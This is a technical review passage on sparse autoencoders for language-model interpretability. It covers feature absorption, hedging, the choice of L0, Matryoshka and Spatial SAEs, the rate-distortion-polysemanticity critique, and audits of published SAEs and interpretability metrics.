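Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The researchers also found it in L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Raising L0 only partly helps, because first-letter latents then tend to activate on words that start with other letters. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations.

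The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since a given word always starts with the same letter, so absorption may be less common for other concepts. Absorption would matter most for a latent meant to detect something like deception, where a researcher needs to know about every case.

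### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, but a narrow SAE has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by adding part of the other concept to that latent.

They analysed an SAE with a single latent and two concepts at right angles, A and B. A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with B on 10%, and the remaining inputs contain neither. Suppose that the encoder row equals the decoder direction and that there are no offsets or penalty. The direction that minimises the average error is then about 0.96A + 0.29B:

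| Latent's direction | Error on A alone | Error on A and B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.96A + 0.29B | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on every input that contains A, but it avoids the large error when B is also present, so its overall squared error is lower.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When B occurs more often with A than without it, the latent takes in some of B. A strong L1 penalty can prevent this, because a latent that also responds to B alone is active more often. When B occurs less often with A than without it, the latent takes in a negative amount of B, and the penalty doesn't help. In this toy setting, correlation alone does no harm if the SAE has a latent for each concept.

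Real SAEs probably lack latents for many concepts, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal. To measure it, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

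On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and some remained at 65,536. What remained may be partly an artefact, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary drift during training could therefore line up with new latents more than with random directions. A more convincing example comes from adding one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in HTML, and the old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

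BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs in these tests. The researchers suggest that the L1 penalty may reduce mixing between positively correlated concepts, as it did in the toy experiment. If so, removing the penalty to fix shrinkage also removes some protection against mixed latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by changing the training objective, and they can use any of the usual activation functions. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes, such as 2,048 and 6,144, up to the full width. For each size m, the SAE must reconstruct the input using only its first m latents. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

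The first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is active on "short", the small dictionary's error is 1, because it can't represent t. If absorption makes the latent inactive, the error rises to 2, so the loss now penalizes absorption.

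The effect appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words was inactive on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names was still active on "Lily".

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs. The Matryoshka SAEs used BatchTopK as their activation function, so the comparison with ordinary BatchTopK isolates the change in objective. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

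| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better than the other designs at removing spurious correlations and at deleting one class without affecting others. Their automated interpretability scores were similar to BatchTopK's. As the width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, most of their scores improved or stayed level, while other designs' scores often fell. Training with five dictionary sizes took about 50% longer.

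Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come from short-sighted training objectives and that simple changes can overcome them. The work on hedging casts doubt on this, because the smallest dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, which hedge the most. If a "starts with S" latent is the only one available to reconstruct "short", it can lower the error by including a little of the direction for "short", and the same applies to other common S words.

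Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific concept to a general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it. They gave each dictionary size its own weight in the loss so that the two effects could cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, weighting the inner dictionary's loss by 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE.

On Gemma 2 2B, the best setting overall gave each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing and on deleting single classes, and absorption stayed low. Larger inner weights worked better for removing spurious correlations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to balance the two faults for every concept.

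The nested objective also does not ensure that training finds the same latents each time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that useful latents may not recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE can also mix concepts when it has enough latents but too few of them can be active at once. If an input contains five concepts and only three latents can be active, two concepts go unrepresented, just as if they had no latents. *Sparse but Wrong* treats this as another form of hedging.

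Its smallest experiment uses five concepts at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are active on average. The first concept is positively correlated with the other four, which aren't correlated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each took in part of the first one. When the correlations were negative, the latents took in a negative part of it.

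This could affect almost every latent in a language model's SAE, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger experiment had 50 concepts, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were correct, while with an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. An SAE built from the true concepts and limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the same L0 and mixed latents.

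An SAE with a better sparsity-fidelity curve can therefore have worse latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the one with the correct dictionary, so anyone choosing by these curves would reject the correct SAE for ones whose latents barely resembled the true concepts. Many published comparisons between gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs rely on such curves, often at an L0 below 100. These results don't show that any one design gains more from mixing than the others, but they weaken the case for treating a small lead in accuracy as an improvement.

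### Finding the right L0

In a real model, nobody knows how many concepts are active. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure based on the decoder. For each input in a batch, it subtracts b_dec and takes the inner product with every decoder direction. If the latents are monosemantic, most directions are largely unrelated to any given input, so most of these products are close to zero. Mixed latents give larger products because they contain parts of many concepts.

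The score is the n-th largest product per input, calculated over the whole batch. n should be well above any plausible L0, and about half the width works well. To choose L0, a researcher trains SAEs at several values and looks for the lowest score. In the toy model with 50 concepts, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring sign, led to the same L0.

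On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score for BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Sparse probing performance, tested on more than 100 tasks, also peaked near that range. In layer 5 the score had no clear minimum, but it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which again matched the probing peak. A layer of Llama 3.2 1B gave a similar value.

JumpReLU SAEs behaved like BatchTopK SAEs at low L0 but did much better on probing when L0 was too high, probably because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

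The paper also surveyed public SAEs and found that most had an L0 below 100. It concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This conclusion is broader than the measurements support, since they cover three layers of two small models at one width. A narrower SAE has latents for fewer of the active concepts, so its best L0 is probably lower.

The best L0 may also depend on the task. In the absorption study, single Gemma Scope latents detected first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because they vary between letters. But they do show that an L0 below 100 can be reasonable for some purposes.

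The main lesson for choosing k or λ is that L0 affects more than the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It is worth training SAEs at a range of L0 values, including some well above 100, and comparing their decoder scores and their results on a task with known answers. When the right L0 is uncertain, the toy results suggest that too high is safer than too low.

In the toy model, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered. This supports the old practice of starting with a large k and lowering it. Adjusting L0 automatically to minimise the decoder score worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

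### An audit of public SAEs

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) audited more than 600 SAEs, including the 252 released with *SAEBench*. Their results suggest that the latents that contribute most to an SAE's output are often among its worst. They ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the sum of all latent values on an input. The ten most frequently active latents typically account for 7.8% of that sum, even in SAEs with many thousands of latents.

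The test for hidden polysemanticity used a form of automated interpretability scoring. Given only a latent's description, a language model had to rank three new texts by the latent's value, which was low, medium or high. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The success rate was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but consistent, with dominant latents scoring lower in 65% of SAEs. Among the *SAEBench* SAEs, the gap was 6.3 percentage points on Pythia-160M and 2.8 on Gemma 2 2B.

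A latent can fail this test because its description is poor, even if it isn't polysemantic. Zhang and Wang therefore repeated the comparison on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, where no language model has to judge. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Two latents counted as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

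Some of these pairs split one concept across contexts, which the paper calls sharding. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens, and together on only 7, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely by a similar amount. An SAE with many such pairs can look sparse and accurate while representing fewer distinct concepts than its width suggests.

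The audit gives no clear answer on whether the design matters. The table shows the success rate of the most dominant quarter minus that of the rest, in percentage points, with the median L0 of each design's SAEs across the audit:

| Design | Gap, all SAEs tested | Gap, *SAEBench* on Pythia-160M | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 | −9.8 | 49 |
| TopK | −5.1 | −8.0 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | −8.2 | 50 |
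| p-annealing | −3.2 | −5.0 | 292 |
| Standard | −1.1 | −7.2 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 | −4.8 | 682 |
| Gated | +1.7 | −1.1 | 1,383 |

On language models, gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant deficit, but they were by far the least sparse. The typical gated SAE had more active latents than its input had coordinates, so no latent could dominate much. On the synthetic data, where Zhang and Wang controlled sparsity during training, only 3 of the 15 gated SAEs had a significant deficit, but all 15 JumpReLU SAEs did, the worst result of any design. JumpReLU's good result on language models therefore probably comes from its high L0. The gated design did well in both settings, but a fair test on language models would need gated SAEs as sparse as the others.

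## The criticism that polysemanticity comes from the data

Absorption, hedging and the mixing that a low L0 causes all depend on which concepts occur together. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use this fact to criticise recent SAE research. They cite the papers that introduced the gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and write that these designs "treat polysemanticity as an optimization byproduct to be engineered away". They argue that polysemanticity is more fundamentally a data problem. If two concepts often appear together, a latent that mixes them may be the best solution to the training objective, in which case a better optimiser would find that solution more reliably.

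### A third quantity beside sparsity and accuracy

Mencattini and colleagues borrow their terms from information theory. The rate, R, is the average L0, and the distortion, D, is the average squared reconstruction error. In image compression, a low rate and a low distortion don't guarantee a picture that looks right, so researchers there added a third quantity for visual quality. Mencattini and colleagues use polysemanticity as their third quantity.

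This definition of polysemanticity requires known concept directions, so researchers can calculate it only on synthetic data. For each latent, let c be its cosine similarity to the concept direction it matches best, ignoring sign. The latent scores 1 − c², and the SAE's polysemanticity, P, is the average over all latents. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0. If the concepts are at right angles to each other, a latent midway between two of them has c ≈ 0.71 and scores 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten scores 0.9.

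The result can depend on whether P uses the decoder directions or the encoder rows. In the earlier example of absorption, the "starts with S" latent had the correct decoder direction, which scores 0, but its encoder row, s − t, scores 0.5. P also doesn't penalise duplicates, so ten latents for the same concept would get a perfect score.

### What the general theorem proves

The most general result is that, for a given class of SAEs, a stricter limit on P can never reduce the lowest rate achievable under a given limit on D. It also can never reduce the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate.

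Every SAE with a P of at most 0.1 also has a P of at most 0.2, so the best SAE under the stricter limit can't be better than the best under the looser one.

This argument works for any requirement. Requiring the first latent's decoder direction to have a positive first coordinate, for example, could also only raise the best achievable rate or leave it unchanged. The theorem therefore isn't specific to polysemanticity, and it allows for cases where requiring monosemanticity doesn't raise the rate. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that this happens for some data, but they also write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", which the theorem doesn't show.

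### An example with three concepts

To find out when the cost is above zero, Mencattini and colleagues make the stronger assumptions that the concept directions are at right angles, every concept present has the value 1, and the SAE has no offsets. Each latent stands for one concept or a plain sum of several, so a reconstruction is always a set of concepts. The squared error is then the number of concepts in either the input or the reconstruction but not both.

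Their example has three concepts, i, j and k, and two SAEs with two latents each. K is 2, so both latents can be active at once. One SAE has a latent for i and a latent for j. The other has a latent for k and a latent that is active only when i and j are both present. The probabilities in the table are made up for illustration.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error, latents for i and for j | Error, latents for i + j and for k |
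|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| i | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| j | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| i, j | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| i, k | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| j, k | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j, k | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A monosemantic SAE with two latents has to leave out one of the three concepts. Its error is 0.30 if it leaves out k, 0.32 if it leaves out j and 0.33 if it leaves out i. The mixed SAE's error is half the lowest of these, and its P is 0.25.

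Write p_ij for the probability that exactly i and j are present, and likewise for the other combinations. The mixed SAE beats the one with latents for i and j when

p_k + p_ijk > p_i + p_j

In the example this is 0.25 > 0.10. The term p_ij doesn't appear because both SAEs perfectly reconstruct inputs where i and j occur together. Mixing i and j gives a lower overall error because it frees a latent for k, and it adds little error of its own because i and j rarely occur without each other.

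Against an SAE with latents for j and k, the condition is

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

This means that i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j. In the example the share is 78%.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that the frequency with which concepts occur together matters, not whether they are correlated. The distinction is important for common concepts. If i, j and k are independent and each is present on 80% of inputs, the mixed SAE has an error of 0.32 and a monosemantic one 0.80. For rare concepts the distinction mostly disappears. If i is present on 1% of all inputs but on more than half of those with j, it is over 50 times as likely when j is present as it is overall, so the two are also correlated.

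The all-or-nothing reconstructions also understate the benefit of mixing. A real latent for i and j can output a smaller value when only i is present, which reduces the error on that input from 1 to 0.5. The mixed SAE's average error would then be 0.075. Partial mixing can also reduce error when two concepts occur together less than half the time, as in the earlier hedging example, where B was present on only a quarter of the inputs that contained A.

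### Adding latents to the example

With a third latent, a monosemantic SAE can represent all three concepts, so hedging no longer helps. It loses 0.05 with K = 2, because it has to drop one concept when all three are present, and nothing with K = 3.

Extra width removes one reason for mixing concepts but creates another, because mixing can still lower L0. The monosemantic SAE with no error has an average L0 of 0.95. If we add a fourth latent for i and j together, and the separate latents for i and j are active only when the other concept is absent, the error is still zero but the average L0 falls to 0.70. Even a very small L0 penalty would favour this change, and the same reduction in L0 leads to absorption.

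Mencattini and colleagues call the extra L0 that monosemanticity requires a rate tax. Under their assumptions, each active latent in a monosemantic SAE accounts for one concept and removes 1 from the squared error, provided that it is active only when its concept is present. It follows that

D + R = the average number of concepts present

In the example the average is 0.95, so a monosemantic SAE with zero error needs an L0 of 0.95, which is 0.25 higher than that of the four-latent mixed SAE.

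Their second theorem states, more generally, that if monosemantic SAEs can match a mixed SAE's error only at a higher rate, that rate is at least the average number of concepts present minus δ, where δ is the largest error among the monosemantic SAEs that match the mixed one. The theorem bounds the higher rate but doesn't prove that monosemantic SAEs need one, because it assumes that none of them does as well at the same rate. It also doesn't cover the case with two latents, where no monosemantic SAE can match the mixed SAE's error at any rate.

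### How far the results reach

The toy model leaves out superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. Its concepts are all at right angles, so an SAE wider than its input would have enough latents for every concept. The strongest results about reconstruction error assume too few latents and wouldn't apply to such an SAE. Real SAEs probably lack latents for many concepts, though, so that assumption may still be realistic.

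Mencattini and colleagues also ran simulations with superposition. They trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, with k from 1 to 8, and added a penalty on polysemanticity whose strength they varied. Lower polysemanticity came with a higher L0, a larger error or both. They tested only one training method, and another might reduce polysemanticity with a smaller increase in L0 or error. Nobody could apply the penalty to a language model, since it requires knowing the true concepts.

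The theorems also compare SAEs only within a fixed class. In the example, going from two latents to three changed the class, and the extra error disappeared. A new kind of encoder changes the class too, so the theorems can't rule out that a better design would reduce polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion.

Mencattini and colleagues draw two different conclusions. After presenting the toy model, they write that reducing polysemanticity without a trade-off requires changing the training data, "not the architecture or the optimizer". At the end of the paper, they say that architectures, optimisation and data must work together. The second conclusion fits their results much better. Even so, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises their paper as showing that forcing latents to be monosemantic makes an SAE less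 accurate and less sparse, without mentioning the paper's assumptions.

The toy model also shows a limit to changing the data. If inputs with only i or only j were more than two and a half times as common relative to the rest, the monosemantic SAE with latents for i and j would do better under the all-or-nothing rule, but it would still have no latent for k. To change the data this way for a real model, researchers would also have to know which inputs contain which concepts before training the SAE meant to find those concepts.

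Mencattini and colleagues suggest controlling the meaning of the training data, but they don't test this on a language model. Ghosh and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They found that training on spread-out samples usually gave higher automated interpretability scores but worse reconstructions.

### Whether the charge fits the designs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the gated SAE to remove shrinkage and improve reconstruction, and claimed only that its latents were about as interpretable as those of a standard SAE. They designed the JumpReLU SAE to reconstruct more accurately at a given L0 without making the latents harder to interpret.

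Neither paper presents its design as a way to fix polysemanticity, so the criticism mostly doesn't apply to them. Removing shrinkage is a separate aim, since a latent that mixes concepts i and j can still have exactly the right value. Shrinkage can't occur in the toy model, because every concept has a value of 0 or 1 in the reconstruction.

The criticism applies better to OpenAI's work on TopK. Gao and colleagues list greater monosemanticity among the advantages of TopK, because it sets weak activations to zero. But they also found that many activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", and thought that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might solve this. In the toy model, extra latents can prevent hedging, which supports part of this hope. Gao and colleagues also agree with their critics that a better sparsity-fidelity curve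 isn't the end goal.

The criticism applies most clearly to the Matryoshka paper, which attributes absorption and similar faults to short-sighted training objectives. But such an objective can fail because of a particular pattern in the data. Absorption requires both a hierarchy of concepts and an objective that rewards leaving the general latent inactive, so changing either could prevent it.

### Mixed latents without co-occurrence

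Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can be polysemantic even if the concepts it is trained on never occur together, so co-occurrence is not the only cause of polysemanticity. They assume concepts are so rare that inputs with two or more of them contribute almost nothing to the loss.

Their example has two concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1. The first latent's encoder row is (1, 1), and its decoder direction is (½, ½). This latent has a value of 1 for either concept, so the SAE reconstructs both as (½, ½). The second latent is dead. The squared error is 0.5 on each concept, although an SAE with one latent per concept would have no error.

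Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't improve this SAE, as long as the first latent still responds to both concepts. The best compromise between the two directions for a fixed encoder is (½, ½), and the best value on either input for a fixed decoder is 1. The gradient is zero, so training stops. Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every way of dividing the concepts among the latents, as long as some latent gets at least two concepts and an encoder can produce that division. This kind of polysemanticity is a fault of optimisation, because a better solution exists for the same data.

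The proof doesn't establish how often real training gets stuck like this. Training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape a point where neither can improve alone. The theory is also accurate only if the average input contains far fewer than one concept. Even Tang and colleagues' own synthetic benchmark, with 1,000 concepts that are each absent 99% of the time, averages about ten concepts per input.

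They also tested whether resetting dead latents helps an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B escape. With resets, the reconstruction error ended lower, as the theory predicts. They didn't measure whether the latents became less polysemantic.

The synthetic benchmark gives more direct evidence that the design matters. A concept counted as recovered only if a latent had a similarity above 0.95 to its true direction. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 84% to 85% of the concepts, while standard and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. All five designs were tested on the same kind of data, so co-occurrence alone can't explain the difference, though an unsuitable bandwidth may have lowered JumpReLU's result.

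Another result from Tang and colleagues fits neither explanation. If an SAE has more latents than there are concepts, it can reconstruct each concept perfectly without having a latent for any of them. A wrong dictionary can then have the same loss as a correct one, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. Their remedy, feature anchoring, keeps a few latents close to known concept directions. On the benchmark, this raised recovery of the other concepts by three to five percentage points for the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

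Researchers can separate the two main explanations by starting an SAE at the correct solution and continuing to train it. If it stays there, the correct solution is at least a local minimum of the objective, and an SAE that ends up elsewhere has failed to find it. If it moves away, mixing features lowers the loss.

In a toy experiment, Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with three latents on four concepts. Its latents were nearly monosemantic at first, then rotated into mixtures of concepts as its error fell. A toy SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* similarly left the correct solution when its L0 was too low. However, another SAE in that paper, which started at an L0 of 2, never fully recovered even though a correct solution was available.

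### Overlapping directions

Concepts can also interfere because of how the language model arranges them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study concepts that occur independently but overlap in direction. They prove that an SAE can fully recover such concepts when they are extremely sparse, but generally not otherwise.

In one of their examples, three concepts share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The concepts' true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third partly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent. This resembles shrinkage, but the example has no L1 penalty to remove. The dictionary is correct, and only the latents' values are wrong.

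This happens only when the two opposed concepts are present together, so co-occurrence matters here as well. But the damage also depends on the angle between their directions, which the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues fixes at 90°. Cui and colleagues propose changing the training loss to give less weight to coordinates of the activation vector that mix more concepts. In their experiments, this made latents more monosemantic without changing the data. Their theory covers only SAEs that use the decoder's transpose as the encoder and have no offsets.

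### An algorithm with a recovery guarantee

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that provably finds every concept under certain conditions. The method, bias adaptation, sets a target frequency for each latent and adjusts the latent's offset during training so that it is active about that often. This requires no sparsity penalty and also prevents latents from dying.

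A practical version, group bias adaptation, gives different target frequencies to different groups of latents. In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) explain that this helps because a latent learns a concept most reliably when it activates about as often as the concept occurs. They call this neuron resonance. Their theory suggests that for a concept with frequency f, the latent's frequency should lie between f and roughly √f. If a concept occurs in one input in 10,000, that range is 0.01% to 1%.

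The theorem covers a simplified method with fixed offsets, in which latents learn independently of each other. If concept directions are random, each input contains only a few concepts, and no concept is much rarer than the others, then every concept ends up with at least one latent that points almost exactly along its direction.

The theorem doesn't show that the other latents are monosemantic, and there could be very many of them. It requires roughly a million latents per concept when the target frequency is 1% and each input has three equally strong concepts. The simulations needed only a few per concept, probably because in real training, one latent learning something makes the others less likely to learn it.

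The guarantee also has a condition that supports the data view. For any two concepts, the share of the first concept's inputs that also contain the second must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts. This limit is about 6% with 256 concepts and 0.1% with a million. In simulations with 256 concepts, recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached the limit. Every input that contains the word "short" also contains a word starting with S, so the share for those two concepts is 100%, and the guarantee doesn't cover hierarchies like this, which cause absorption.

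Chen and colleagues report that group bias adaptation performs better than existing methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, and its latents were more consistent across training runs than TopK's. They regard TopK as inconsistent, but Song and colleagues found it among the most consistent designs.

### A training objective that uses the structure of images

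In October 2026, the three critics and several co-authors published a new SAE design in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026). A vision model divides an image into small square patches and gives each patch its own activation vector. An ordinary SAE's loss treats these vectors separately, so shuffling the patches wouldn't change it. But objects usually cover several neighbouring patches, and ordinary SAEs often divide one object among several latents or leave holes in the area where a latent is active.

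Their Spatial-SAE divides its latents into two groups. The first group predicts a patch's content from its neighbours, and the second encodes what the first does not capture, such as edges and small objects. A spatial term in the loss encourages neighbouring patches to have similar values for the first group and different values for the second. The design works with any of the usual activation functions.

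On synthetic images with known concepts, the researchers compared 300 pairs of SAEs for each activation function. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better than an ordinary SAE:

| Activation function | Lower polysemanticity | Better F1 for concepts | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 87.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |

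For three of the functions, less polysemanticity came with worse reconstruction, as expected from the trade-off. For JumpReLU, both usually improved, which shows that a better design can reduce polysemanticity and reconstruction error together on unchanged data. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the best SAEs in a class, because the ordinary JumpReLU SAEs may have been far from the best. The spatial term contributed to the gains, raising F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points over the same two-group SAE without it.

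The researchers then trained SAEs on activations from the vision model DINOv2. The spatial design gave more interpretable latents with all four activation functions. With TopK, the score for how well the best latent detects each labelled class rose from 57.5 to 65.4. In a blind evaluation, a language model also rated the latents as more monosemantic.

The researchers describe the loss in reconstruction quality as modest. The share of variance explained was 0.11 lower for content that varies slowly across the image, and 0.37 lower for the finest detail. That loss is acceptable for finding whole objects but large for studying small details.

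This study supports the milder version of the criticism. The researchers reduced polysemanticity without changing the training data, by building a known pattern in that data into the design. Hindupur and colleagues similarly argued that an SAE should fit the geometry of the concepts. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for text, where related words can be far apart.

### An audit of interpretability metrics

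Nobody can calculate P for a language model, so researchers rely on substitutes such as the metrics in *SAEBench*. Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to audit nine of them. They took pairs of published SAEs in which one was at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. They predicted that the better one would be more polysemantic. A pair counts as a violation if the metric ranks the better SAE as less polysemantic. A faithful metric should have no violations, and a random one would have 50%. The results for SAEs trained on Gemma were:

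| Metric | Violations, TopK | Violations, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Disentanglement (RAVEL) | 73% | 86% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53% | 86% |
| Isolation (RAVEL) | 52% | 78% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting of a concept among latents | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

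Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive, is the worst. The same numbers could also mean that the prediction is wrong for real SAEs. Sparser and more accurate SAEs may have more interpretable latents.

The prediction doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares the best SAEs possible under different limits. An SAE with higher L0 and error than another may still be the best possible at a lower polysemanticity. In the two-latent example, the best monosemantic SAE has an error of 0.30 and an L0 of 0.65, while the mixed SAE has an error of 0.15 and an L0 of 0.55. But the SAE with higher L0 and error may instead be poorly trained and also more polysemantic. A faithful metric would then rank the sparser, more accurate SAE as less polysemantic, which the audit would count as a violation.

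The choice of pairs makes this problem worse. For TopK SAEs with the same width and training, a higher L0 normally gives a lower error, so neither SAE in a pair is better on both L0 and error. Most of the pairs in the audit must therefore differ in something else, such as width or training length. Wider SAEs belong to a different class, and the theorem doesn't compare classes.

Automated interpretability may still be a poor measure of polysemanticity, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAE scored almost as high on it as a fully trained one. But the audit can't show whether the metric is poor or the prediction is wrong.

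Comparing SAEs at the same width and L0 tests the trade-off more directly. In the earlier tests on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs but explained less variance. The drop in explained variance was in the direction that Mencattini and colleagues predict, but it was small, and the reduction in absorption came from a new training objective.
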